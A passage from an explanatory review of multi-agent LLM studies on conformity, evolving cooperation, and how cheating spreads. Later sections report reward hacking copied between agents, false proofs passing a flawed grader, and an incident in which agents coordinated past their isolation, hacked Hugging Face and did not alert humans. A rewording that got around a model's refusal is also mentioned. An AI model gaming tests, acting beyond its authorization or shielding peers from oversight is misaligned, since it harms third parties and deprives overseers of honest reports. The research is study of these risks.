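where β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Physicists use the same formula for magnets. It is also the Fermi rule from evolutionary game theory, except that it depends on how many agents support an option and not on how much they earn. With β = 3, an agent joins a 60% majority 77% of the time. With β = 1, it does so only 60% of the time, and the group never moves far from an even split.

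Full agreement also requires that agents rarely stray from it. When everyone agrees, each agent has a probability of about e^(−2β) of picking the other option. Among N agents, fewer than one strays per round on average if β exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Most models followed the majority less closely in larger groups, so each had a critical size beyond which agreement became practically impossible. The preprint puts this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

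The comparison with people is loose because De Marzo and colleagues did not ask groups of people to choose between k and z from a list. The human figure of roughly 200 is Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain. The critical sizes also apply only to agents that must read everyone's opinion. In the naming game, Llama 3 agents reached agreement in groups of 200, far above the limit of 30, by dealing with one partner at a time.

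### When one rule is better

Letters of the alphabet are equally good, but ethical conventions are not. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) repeated the list experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of meaningful opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They added a term h for the model's own preference:

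P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))].

Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always settled on "gender self-identification" when they started evenly split between it and "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", virtually every group kept it. When the choice was between two energy options, the groups settled on renewable energy from any starting point.

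A group can remain stuck with the option its members like less if β is above 1 and h is below a limit that depends on β. The formula gives the exact limit, and the table expresses it as how often an agent picks its preferred option when the rest of the group is evenly split.

| Majority force β | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 99% |

At β = 3, agents that choose the better rule nine times out of ten in an evenly split group can still keep each other using the worse rule. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini.

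Temporary pressure can therefore have permanent effects. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50, the group switched to that position and kept it after the 35 had left. Adding 225 supporters of non-renewable energy changed the group's opinion only while they were present. For some pairs of opinions, a minority of less than 10% was enough. Agents respond to the majority they see, so a few agents that post very often could have the effect of many.

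These experiments exaggerate the pressure that most working agents face. The models saw only a list of names and opinions, with no arguments, and had to answer with only an opinion, mostly with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. "Misaligned" here means contrary to what the group would choose from an even start, so the term reflects the model's preferences and doesn't imply that either opinion is right. The experiments also didn't test whether agents would act against a preference as they would state an opinion against it, though other experiments show that cheating can spread by example.

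The harm from a bad ethical convention often falls on people outside the game. Suppose that agents negotiating for companies can either disclose hidden fees to customers or leave them out, and that a deal goes through smoothly only if both agents do the same. Both rules work equally well for the agents, so their payoffs don't favor honesty. The customers' losses affect which rule the agents adopt only if someone makes those losses count, for example by fining the companies or training the models to care about customers. If the agents punished each other for deviating, they would protect whichever rule came first.

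Even when agents benefit from the better rule, they may not adopt it without help. In the example of the two reviewers, a group whose members review their own work will keep doing so until more than 60% of them review their partners' work instead. A developer could pass that threshold by giving most agents the same instruction on the same day, and could withdraw it once the new habit was established. Someone who preferred the worse rule could use the same method, and in this example would need to instruct only 10 of the 24 agents instead of 15.

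## Which strategies win when AI agents compete and are imitated

The naming game kept the same agents throughout, so a rule could not spread by earning its users more than rival rules did. In other experiments, language-model agents play for points, high scorers survive or are imitated, and the process repeats. Cooperation spread in some of these experiments and collapsed in others. One model did well in an experiment where cooperation spread and badly in one where it collapsed.

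### Ten generations of the donor game

Much of this work builds on the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes. Twelve agents running on one model started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient and never meeting the same partner twice. A donor saw what share of its units the recipient had last given away, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds. The six agents with the most units survived into the next generation. Six new agents joined them, and read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Each model went through five runs of ten generations.

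Donations compound because recipients can pass on what they receive. If every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units, compared with 10 if nobody gave anything. The average would be about 170 if every donor gave 40%, 390 at 50%, and 930 at 60%. A modest change in generosity can therefore look dramatic on a graph of final resources.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations clearly grew richer on average, and they did so in three of five runs. GPT-4o's populations declined slightly in all five, while several of Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose and then crashed. The strategies also diverged. One first-generation Claude agent opened by donating 40%, and one from the tenth generation opened by donating 62%. The corresponding examples for GPT-4o were 20% and 6%.

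In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population that starts below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection, as in the bistable games described earlier. Five runs are too few to establish this, because even if early generosity had no effect, the three successful runs would have the three most generous first generations one time in ten.

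It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the eliminated agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's newcomers often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's often wrote less generous ones. This transmission bias may explain part of both trends.

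In another version, a donor could spend some units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o's agents punished in under 2%, and their results changed little. More of Claude's runs succeeded than before, but its agents punished in only about one encounter in 1,700, almost certainly too rarely to discipline anyone. The improvement may have come from the prompt's warning that others might punish, or from luck in the five runs.

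Another objection is that cooperation is not an equilibrium when players know which round is the last. Vallinder and Hughes did not reveal the length of the game, so their agents could not reason backward from the end. One late Claude strategy planned larger donations in the final 14% of rounds, but its agent could not tell which rounds those were. Even without such reasoning, selection can favor strategies that stop giving near the end. Donors saw the round number, so a strategy that happened to stop giving in round 11 would have saved its last donation and ranked higher. Newcomers could then have copied it, which would have given an advantage to a strategy that stopped in round 9. Ten generations may be too few for cooperation to unravel in this way.

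### Tournaments between written strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing each move. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and ChatGPT-4o turned them all into code. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 points and the cooperator got 0.

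The researchers repeated this with three styles of prompt. One described the game directly, one asked the model to criticize and rewrite its first strategy, and one disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation.

Twelve agents then went through a Moran process, with their total points as fitness. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and, for every match, drew a new strategy from that attitude's 25. An attitude that died out could not return, so every run ended with all twelve agents sharing one attitude.

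Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the tournaments with four newer models, running each setting 500 times instead of 100. The table shows the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, averaged over the three prompt styles. An "equal start" has four agents of each attitude, and an "aggressive majority" has eight aggressive agents and two with each of the other attitudes. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being switched.

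| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 50% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 53% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 32% | 59% |
| *If all attitudes did equally well* | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

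From an equal start without errors, cooperative agents won between 42% and 56% of runs. Neutral agents, which behaved much like cooperative ones, won most of the rest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's payoffs under the direct prompt show why aggression lost. Two cooperative agents earned 2.98 points per round each, two aggressive agents earned 1.00 each, and agents in a mixed pair earned 1.89 each. Cooperative strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat, so an aggressive agent could not exploit them for long. When the population started with equal numbers of each type, an aggressive agent averaged 1.64 points over its 11 matches and a cooperative one averaged 2.59.

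ChatGPT-4o wrote better aggressive strategies. Under the direct prompt, aggressive agents earned 1.81 points against each other, while cooperative agents earned 1.55 against them. When eight of the twelve agents are aggressive, agents of all three attitudes average 1.94 points, so selection initially favors none of them. The aggressive agents won 66% of these runs, almost exactly their starting share.

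These results depend partly on how well each model writes each kind of strategy. When Willis and colleagues entered the agents in a tournament against 11 standard strategies written by people, the cooperative and neutral agents did well and the aggressive agents did badly. Aggressive agents might do better if their strategies were better written.

Errors helped aggressive strategies because cooperative ones retaliated against accidental defections. Under the direct prompt, two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative agents earned 2.99 points each without errors but 2.07 with them. In the 2026 tournaments, aggressive agents took over from an equal start more often when there were errors, for every model and prompt style.

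Asking a model to criticize and rewrite its strategies also helped the aggressive ones win. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an aggressive majority won 59% of runs after rewriting, compared with 12% before. But rewriting also made the aggressive strategies much more cooperative, and a pair of them now earned 2.43 points each instead of 1.00. A population they took over would keep about 70% of the gain from cooperation. A victory for agents labeled "aggressive" can therefore be fairly harmless, although both studies treat the increase in such victories as a danger.

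### Differences between developers' models

Among the newer models, populations of GPT-5.4 Mini resisted aggression best and populations of the two Gemini models resisted it worst. Zúñiga Bolívar found that a model's developer was the best predictor of the outcome, and cites another tournament study in which OpenAI's models were also cooperative and Google's aggressive. In the donor game, however, OpenAI's model did worst. A developer's reputation for cooperative models may therefore not hold for another game or for its next model.

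Models from the same developer can also differ substantially. Under the direct prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's. In runs from an equal start, aggressive agents won 14% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% with each of the other three models.

Some of these differences could come from coding. In the 2026 repeat, each developer's own model turned its strategies into code, so a poor translation could be mistaken for a difference in attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, therefore used GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies from four Chinese models. The table gives the share of aggressive wins under the direct prompt.

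| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 45% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 37% | 75% |

From an equal start, the four Chinese models averaged 5%, the same as the four American ones, so country of origin did not predict how well a model did. The ranking depended on conditions. Qwen3-Max's populations were among the hardest to take over in games without errors and the easiest in games with them.

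Zúñiga Bolívar also had a DeepSeek model redo the code for about a tenth of the strategies. No share moved by more than 6 percentage points, and the developers still differed in how often aggressive strategies won. But in five of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the most frequent winner switched from cooperative to neutral or the reverse. The tournaments can distinguish aggressive strategies from the rest, but they provide little evidence about whether cooperative or neutral ones would prevail.

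### Hundreds of users in larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues found far less cooperation. Each of their 512 simulated users chose Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told it to be either collective or selfish. Each model had already written 512 strategies per game under each instruction, and the user's agent received one of the matching strategies at random. The agents played for 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64. They saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones.

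There were three games:

- Public goods: the game described earlier, with contributions doubled.
- Collective risk: if at least half the group contributes 1 each, disaster is averted and everyone gains 2, including those who contributed nothing.
- Common pool: players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, with restraint or intensively. Under full restraint, it regrows completely every round. If everyone harvests intensively, nothing is left after one round.

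After each generation, users could copy a random peer's model and instruction under the Fermi rule. The chance of copying never exceeded about 73%, and it was usually much closer to 50% because most payoff gaps are far smaller than the maximum. In the public goods game with groups of 64, an agent that always free rides outscores one that always contributes by about a third of the payoff range, which gives the free rider a 58% chance of being copied. This slight advantage accumulates over 2,000 generations.

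The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare is the total reward on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%).

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

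The 23% in the collective risk game is no better than the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. Welfare in that game is lowest when contributions fall just short of the threshold, because the contributors then lose their money and get nothing in return.

The larger the group, the less one player's choice affects the others. When one member of a group of four harvests a full forest intensively, the forest is 16% smaller in the next round. In a group of 64, the same choice shrinks it by less than 1%, so the others have little to react to.

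The collective risk game is difficult even for small groups. Suppose four players each decide once whether to contribute, and a player's three partners each contribute with the same probability. The player's own contribution then decides the outcome at most four times in nine. Its expected gain is at most 0.89, which is less than its cost of 1, so free riding is always better. Strategies that react to earlier rounds can do better, but only 18% of users in groups of four remained collective.

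Willis and colleagues attribute the survival of collective users in small groups to group selection, since a group of four will sometimes consist entirely of them by luck. But the results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, even though playing more games averages out such luck. Reciprocity may explain more. In a group of four, each player responds to only three others, so one player withdrawing cooperation has a noticeable effect.

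The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the instruction. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost equally between collective and selfish instructions. Welfare still reached 91%, because Gemini's selfish strategies harvested sustainably enough in small groups. In groups of 64, users with a selfish GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game.

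### Why the results disagree

Of the newer models, GPT-5.4 Mini had the populations that best resisted aggression in the two-player tournaments, but its selfish strategies took over in the groups of 64. Because both results came from the same model, the difference must be due largely to how the experiments worked.

| | Donor game | Tournaments | 512 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Pairs that meet once | Pairs that play 1,000 rounds | Groups that play 20 rounds |
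| Can agents refuse one particular defector? | Yes, from its record | Yes | No |
| What spreads | Advice that newcomers rewrite | An attitude | A model and an instruction |
| Who spreads it | The top half | Anyone, in proportion to points | A random peer, more often if it earned more |
| Can lost behavior return? | Yes, when newcomers rewrite advice | No | Yes, by random changes |

Agents in the tournaments and the donor game could respond to one partner individually. Agents in the larger groups saw only a total, so they couldn't stop cooperating with a defector without also stopping with everyone else. Their strategies could also take into account that the game would last 20 rounds, and the selfish ones almost always defected in the last. In a 1,000-round game, by contrast, an agent that exploits its partner in the first round can be punished in the 999 that follow.

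The donor game lies in between. When donors could see only the recipient's own last act, instead of three steps back, Claude improved less and Gemini no longer improved. This fits the theory of assessment rules described earlier.

The tournaments also make cooperation look more secure than it is, because aggression cannot return once the last aggressive agent dies. Among the 512 users, by contrast, each model choice and each instruction had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random, so selfishness could return even after it had disappeared.

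The cleanest evidence comes from comparing groups of 4 and 64, because the models, instructions and copying rule stayed the same. The effect of the copying rule is harder to judge because no two of these experiments differ only in that rule. Willis and colleagues did vary the strength of selection, and stronger selection generally left fewer collective users.

### Agents with different moral aims

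Agents can differ in what they value as well as in how they pursue points, as the strategies above do. In 2024 Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi studied reinforcement learners with different moral rewards that chose their partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For example, a utilitarian agent's reward was the two players' combined payoff, while a norm-following agent lost reward for defecting against a partner that had cooperated. Some kinds of moral agent led selfish learners to cooperate more. The study does not show which kind of agent would outlast the rest, because the learners adapted to one another but did not replace one another.

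*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) used language-model agents and added survival and reproduction. Each run began with two agents of each of four types. Universal agents help everyone, reciprocal agents help those who cooperate, kin-focused agents help their family, and selfish agents help nobody. When agents could see each other's types and resources were plentiful, kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs and universal agents in four. Kin-focused agents took help from universal agents and spent their surplus on offspring.

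When types were hidden, universal agents survived in all four runs, reciprocal and kin-focused agents in two each, and selfish agents in none. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and stopped helping them, an error that universal agents cannot make. There were few runs, however, and even if hiding the types made no difference to universal agents, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about one time in seven.

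### What the experimenters decide in advance

In most of these experiments, the researchers set the payoffs and told the agents to maximize them. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that the outcomes then follow largely from the payoffs, as formal models predict. The experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when given something to gain, but they don't show what the models would treat as important by themselves. A purchasing agent, for example, might be told to get a good deal and also tend to help the supplier's agent, with no score for either. Its behavior would then depend on its training, and a game with explicit points largely hides that effect.

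Even rescaling the payoffs can change how much agents cooperate. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which in theory leaves the best choice unchanged. But over 10,000 games, Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the factor, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37% to 45%.

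The scale of the payoffs also changed the effect of instructions. The payoffs were penalties, and when none exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told to be selfish. An experiment that compares "selfish" with "cooperative" agents must therefore check how the agents behave. Willis and colleagues did so in their study of 512 users and found that the selfish strategies were less cooperative overall. In the common pool game, however, strategies written under the word "collective" were closer to the selfish ones than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

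The scale of payoffs also affects imitation. Multiplying all payoffs by ten only speeds up change under the replicator equation, but under the Fermi rule it has the same effect as multiplying the selection strength β by ten. Willis and colleagues rescaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, which makes games comparable, but the researcher still has to choose β.

The prompts often named the game as well. The instructions for the 512 users' agents identified the game at the start as an "N-Player Public Goods Game", which models may recognize from their training data. *CoopEval* (2026) compares ways of sustaining cooperation across several games and found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because it is simple or especially common in training data. Disguising the game helps only a little. In the 2025 tournaments, strategies written for a game disguised as a trade negotiation still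 relied on game theory. The disguise could also affect whether a model wrote a strategy at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive one for a story about academic researchers, so Willis and colleagues changed the story to commercial engineering.

When models write their strategies in advance, a person can inspect them before use, and it becomes practical to run hundreds of agents. But working agents often decide as they go, which may make their behavior less orderly. In Han and colleagues' games, where models chose each move, about 95% of the players whose moves looked most like tit-for-tat did not exactly follow it or any other textbook rule. Written strategies may be more reciprocal, and therefore better at deterring defectors, than the same models would be when choosing move by move.

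Repeating a simulation does not remove this problem. All 500 runs for a given model and prompt in the 2026 tournaments used the same 75 strategies, so they show precisely how those strategies compete but not what the model would write if prompted again. Selection also acted only on the three attitudes. Agents drew a new strategy for every match, so a particularly good one could not spread.

Most of these populations also used a single model, whereas deployed agents will meet agents built on other models. The 512 users could choose among three models, and the model whose selfish strategies were most exploitative generally did best in large groups. A model's success among copies of itself is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do in a mixed population.

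### Separating selection from rewriting

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, avoided two of these problems by never telling their agents about the payoffs and by including a comparison without selection, which the donor game lacked. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts and had no memory or feedback.

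Each answer, right or wrong, earned 100 units of currency. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. When an agent ran out of money, it was removed, and the same model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the comparison, two random agents were replaced each round with rewritten copies of other random agents.

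| | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection, about half as much as in the market with fines. With only ten runs, this rise could be chance, but the model may also tend to add useful instructions when it rewrites a prompt. The final difference between the two groups, 94% against 67%, is statistically significant and a better measure of selection's effect. The donor game had no comparison group without selection, so it is unknown how much selection contributed to Claude's growing generosity.

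Accuracy collapsed in the other market although nobody penalized accurate answers. Agents that wrote out their working were right more often but used more tokens, so the charge for tokens eliminated them. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Ethical habits that take extra work could disappear in the same way. An agent that checks a claim before repeating it, or asks a customer before acting, also uses more tokens, so a market that charges for tokens could favor agents that do neither.

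## How cheating spreads through groups of working agents

The agents in the arithmetic market never saw one another's answers. Agents that work together on software or research usually read each other's files and messages, so a shortcut can pass from one to another even if nobody removes or replaces any agent.

Social contagion occurs when seeing others do something makes an agent more likely to do it. It can easily be mistaken for agents arriving at the same behavior independently. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". If they had started a minute apart, the name would have seemed to spread by copying. Agents in a group may also behave alike because similar agents joined it. If only agents already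 inclined to cheat look for a hidden forum, the forum will be full of cheats whether or not its members influence one another.

An experiment can rule out both explanations by choosing at random which agents see the behavior and keeping the model, task and instructions the same. In the records of a real event, the best evidence is a sequence in which an agent opens a message, mentions it in its reasoning, and then does something it had not been doing before.

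### One accepted cheat

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments testing whether it spreads from one agent to another. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Four fifths of these ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

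Each agent had to write a program and could run it against a set of tests. One test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task as specified. A cheating agent broke these instructions, typically by making its program return the wrong answer for the faulty test.

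Only 7% of Luna's agents cheated when they worked alone. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of teammates' code. Software labeled the code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Vaid planted cheats labeled "accepted" in this record and counted how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
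| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. With an accepted cheat in view, its agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Luna's agents cheated more in teams than alone, even when they had no cheat to copy. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it. The first cheats therefore came from how the instructions described the grading, not from working in a team.

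### Permission or method

An agent can learn from an accepted cheat both that nobody enforces the rule and how to write code that passes. Vaid separated these lessons by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

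Payoff-biased imitation can explain why acceptance encourages copying, but not why agents copy a cheat that was rejected. Those agents may have needed a way to pass, since no honest solution could pass every test. In the first experiment, showing lone agents an unattributed working cheat raised cheating from 4 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. Every agent that cheated in that experiment wrote its own code, so the idea spread rather than the text.

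The habit lasted within a conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. In this case, written notes passed on little of the habit. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

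### From neighbor to neighbor

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code that six neighbors had written in the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted correct code, leaving the other 191 free to choose. On the first of two problems, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with at least one cheating neighbor and 2% for those with none.

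Not all of this was contagion. In the first round, at most the planted cheater's six neighbors, about 3% of the free agents, could have seen a cheat, but 11% of free agents cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none that saw an empty record. The 44% and 2% also don't come from randomly assigned groups, because agents had more cheating neighbors in later rounds, when cheating was more common anyway. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. The task also mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks that worked on the second problem cheated.

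Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derived a condition for a cheat to spread. Suppose that each coder sees k passing submissions, picked at random from earlier work, and that a small share x of these are cheats. The chance that exactly one of the k is a cheat is about kx. If a coder that sees one cheat then uses it with probability θ, about kθx of all attempts are cheats. Coders that see no cheat pass with probability u, so cheats make up about kθx/u of the next passing submissions. Their share is therefore multiplied at each step by

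R = kθ/u.

Cheats spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose k is 5 and θ is 0.1. On easy tasks, where u is 0.8, R is 0.63, and a cheat that starts at 1% of passing work falls to about 0.2% in three steps. On hard tasks, where u is 0.3, R is 1.67, and the same cheat rises to about 4.6%. Hard tasks yield fewer honest solutions to dilute the cheats, so a group is most vulnerable when its work is too difficult.

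To test this, Hu and colleagues trained small models that learned to cheat, then showed their code to 14 models without this training. After seeing ten submissions from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. The rates were much lower when the code came from a second source, whose cheats looked less like ordinary test files. The ranking of developers is nearly the reverse of Vaid's, although the Claude models were older. A model that resists cheating in one set-up may therefore not resist it in another. GPT-5.5's low rate also made it look safer than it was, because when its first attempt failed and it saw the error report, it went on to cheat in 25% of cases.

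On hard tasks, cheating could even grow after the agent that started it had left. Hu and colleagues passed code along chains of agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and comments justifying the cheat became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next. Transmission bias would produce this if the agents added justifications as they rewrote the code. Selection would also produce it if agents were more likely to copy better-justified cheats.

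### False proofs in a shared library

Researchers at Google DeepMind saw cheating spread while they were studying something else, as The Next Web reports in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to collaborate on proving 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library to which the system added every proof the automatic grader accepted. Their instructions warned that cheating would earn no credit.

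The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. One of them then found a flaw in the grader, and less than half an hour later the grader had accepted "proofs" of the other 34. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they passed, and wrote the trick into their own notes. The agents divided as follows:

- 9% cheated from the start
- 5% refused at first and cheated later
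- 24% objected
- 62% never noticed

The 5% that changed their behavior after seeing other agents cheat are the clearest case of contagion. One decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The rules also put pressure on honest agents. Each problem belonged permanently to the first agent whose proof passed, so an agent that waited for the organizers to act would see others claim the remaining problems.

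Nobody had asked the objectors to police the library, but some audited proofs, warned their peers or organized a boycott, and others asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheaters. They could not remove a false proof or reopen a problem themselves, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. Unlike second-order free riders, many of these agents were willing to enforce the rule, but the system gave them no way to do it.

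Only 14 agents cheated, but up to 34 of the 71 results in the library were false. An agent that later learned from the library would have seen a far higher rate of cheating than there was among the agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also examined the records and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

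OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each was supposed to work alone, but some had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. On July 8, one of these agents found a way to leave a public request for help, and others began to answer. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

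Most of these agents already had an answer to submit, which they had obtained by cheating. They believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them, so they hoped to learn how it worked. In fact, OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Conventions and roles on the message board

The agents soon needed rules for sharing files and equipment. An agent could declare itself the "owner" of something, ask others to "HOLD" while it worked, or announce a plan and wait for a "VETO". In one case, a file the group needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what another agent had done in a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked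 the teammate.

The conventions often failed too. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause and overwrote their peers' work. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys, but one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents' written reasoning can help distinguish copying from independent invention, as the history of the mailbox shows. On July 9 an agent created a directory where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, had the same idea because the main board had become too crowded. Others gradually adopted the practice. About eight hours after that, an agent opened a peer's new mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use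 "this new convention", and made its own. Wijk and colleagues treat this as the earliest clear case of copying in the records they searched. They could not have distinguished it from the earlier inventions by counting mailboxes alone.

Agents also took on roles. One agent that was running out of time handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Some agents became recruiters, who persuaded others to run risky experiments, and a few of those gave up their own scores for the group.

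### Peers as justification

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but dismissed the objection, partly because other agents were taking part. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then resumed when a peer wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorization, although no user or developer had given the peer authority to approve the attack.

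The agents kept some scruples. One asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the one whose discoveries had opened the attack. The board therefore had working norms, including a moral one, but they permitted an intrusion that most people would consider far worse than the email.

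A few agents declined to take part. None alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some of those decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Agents with concerns sometimes posted them on the message board instead.

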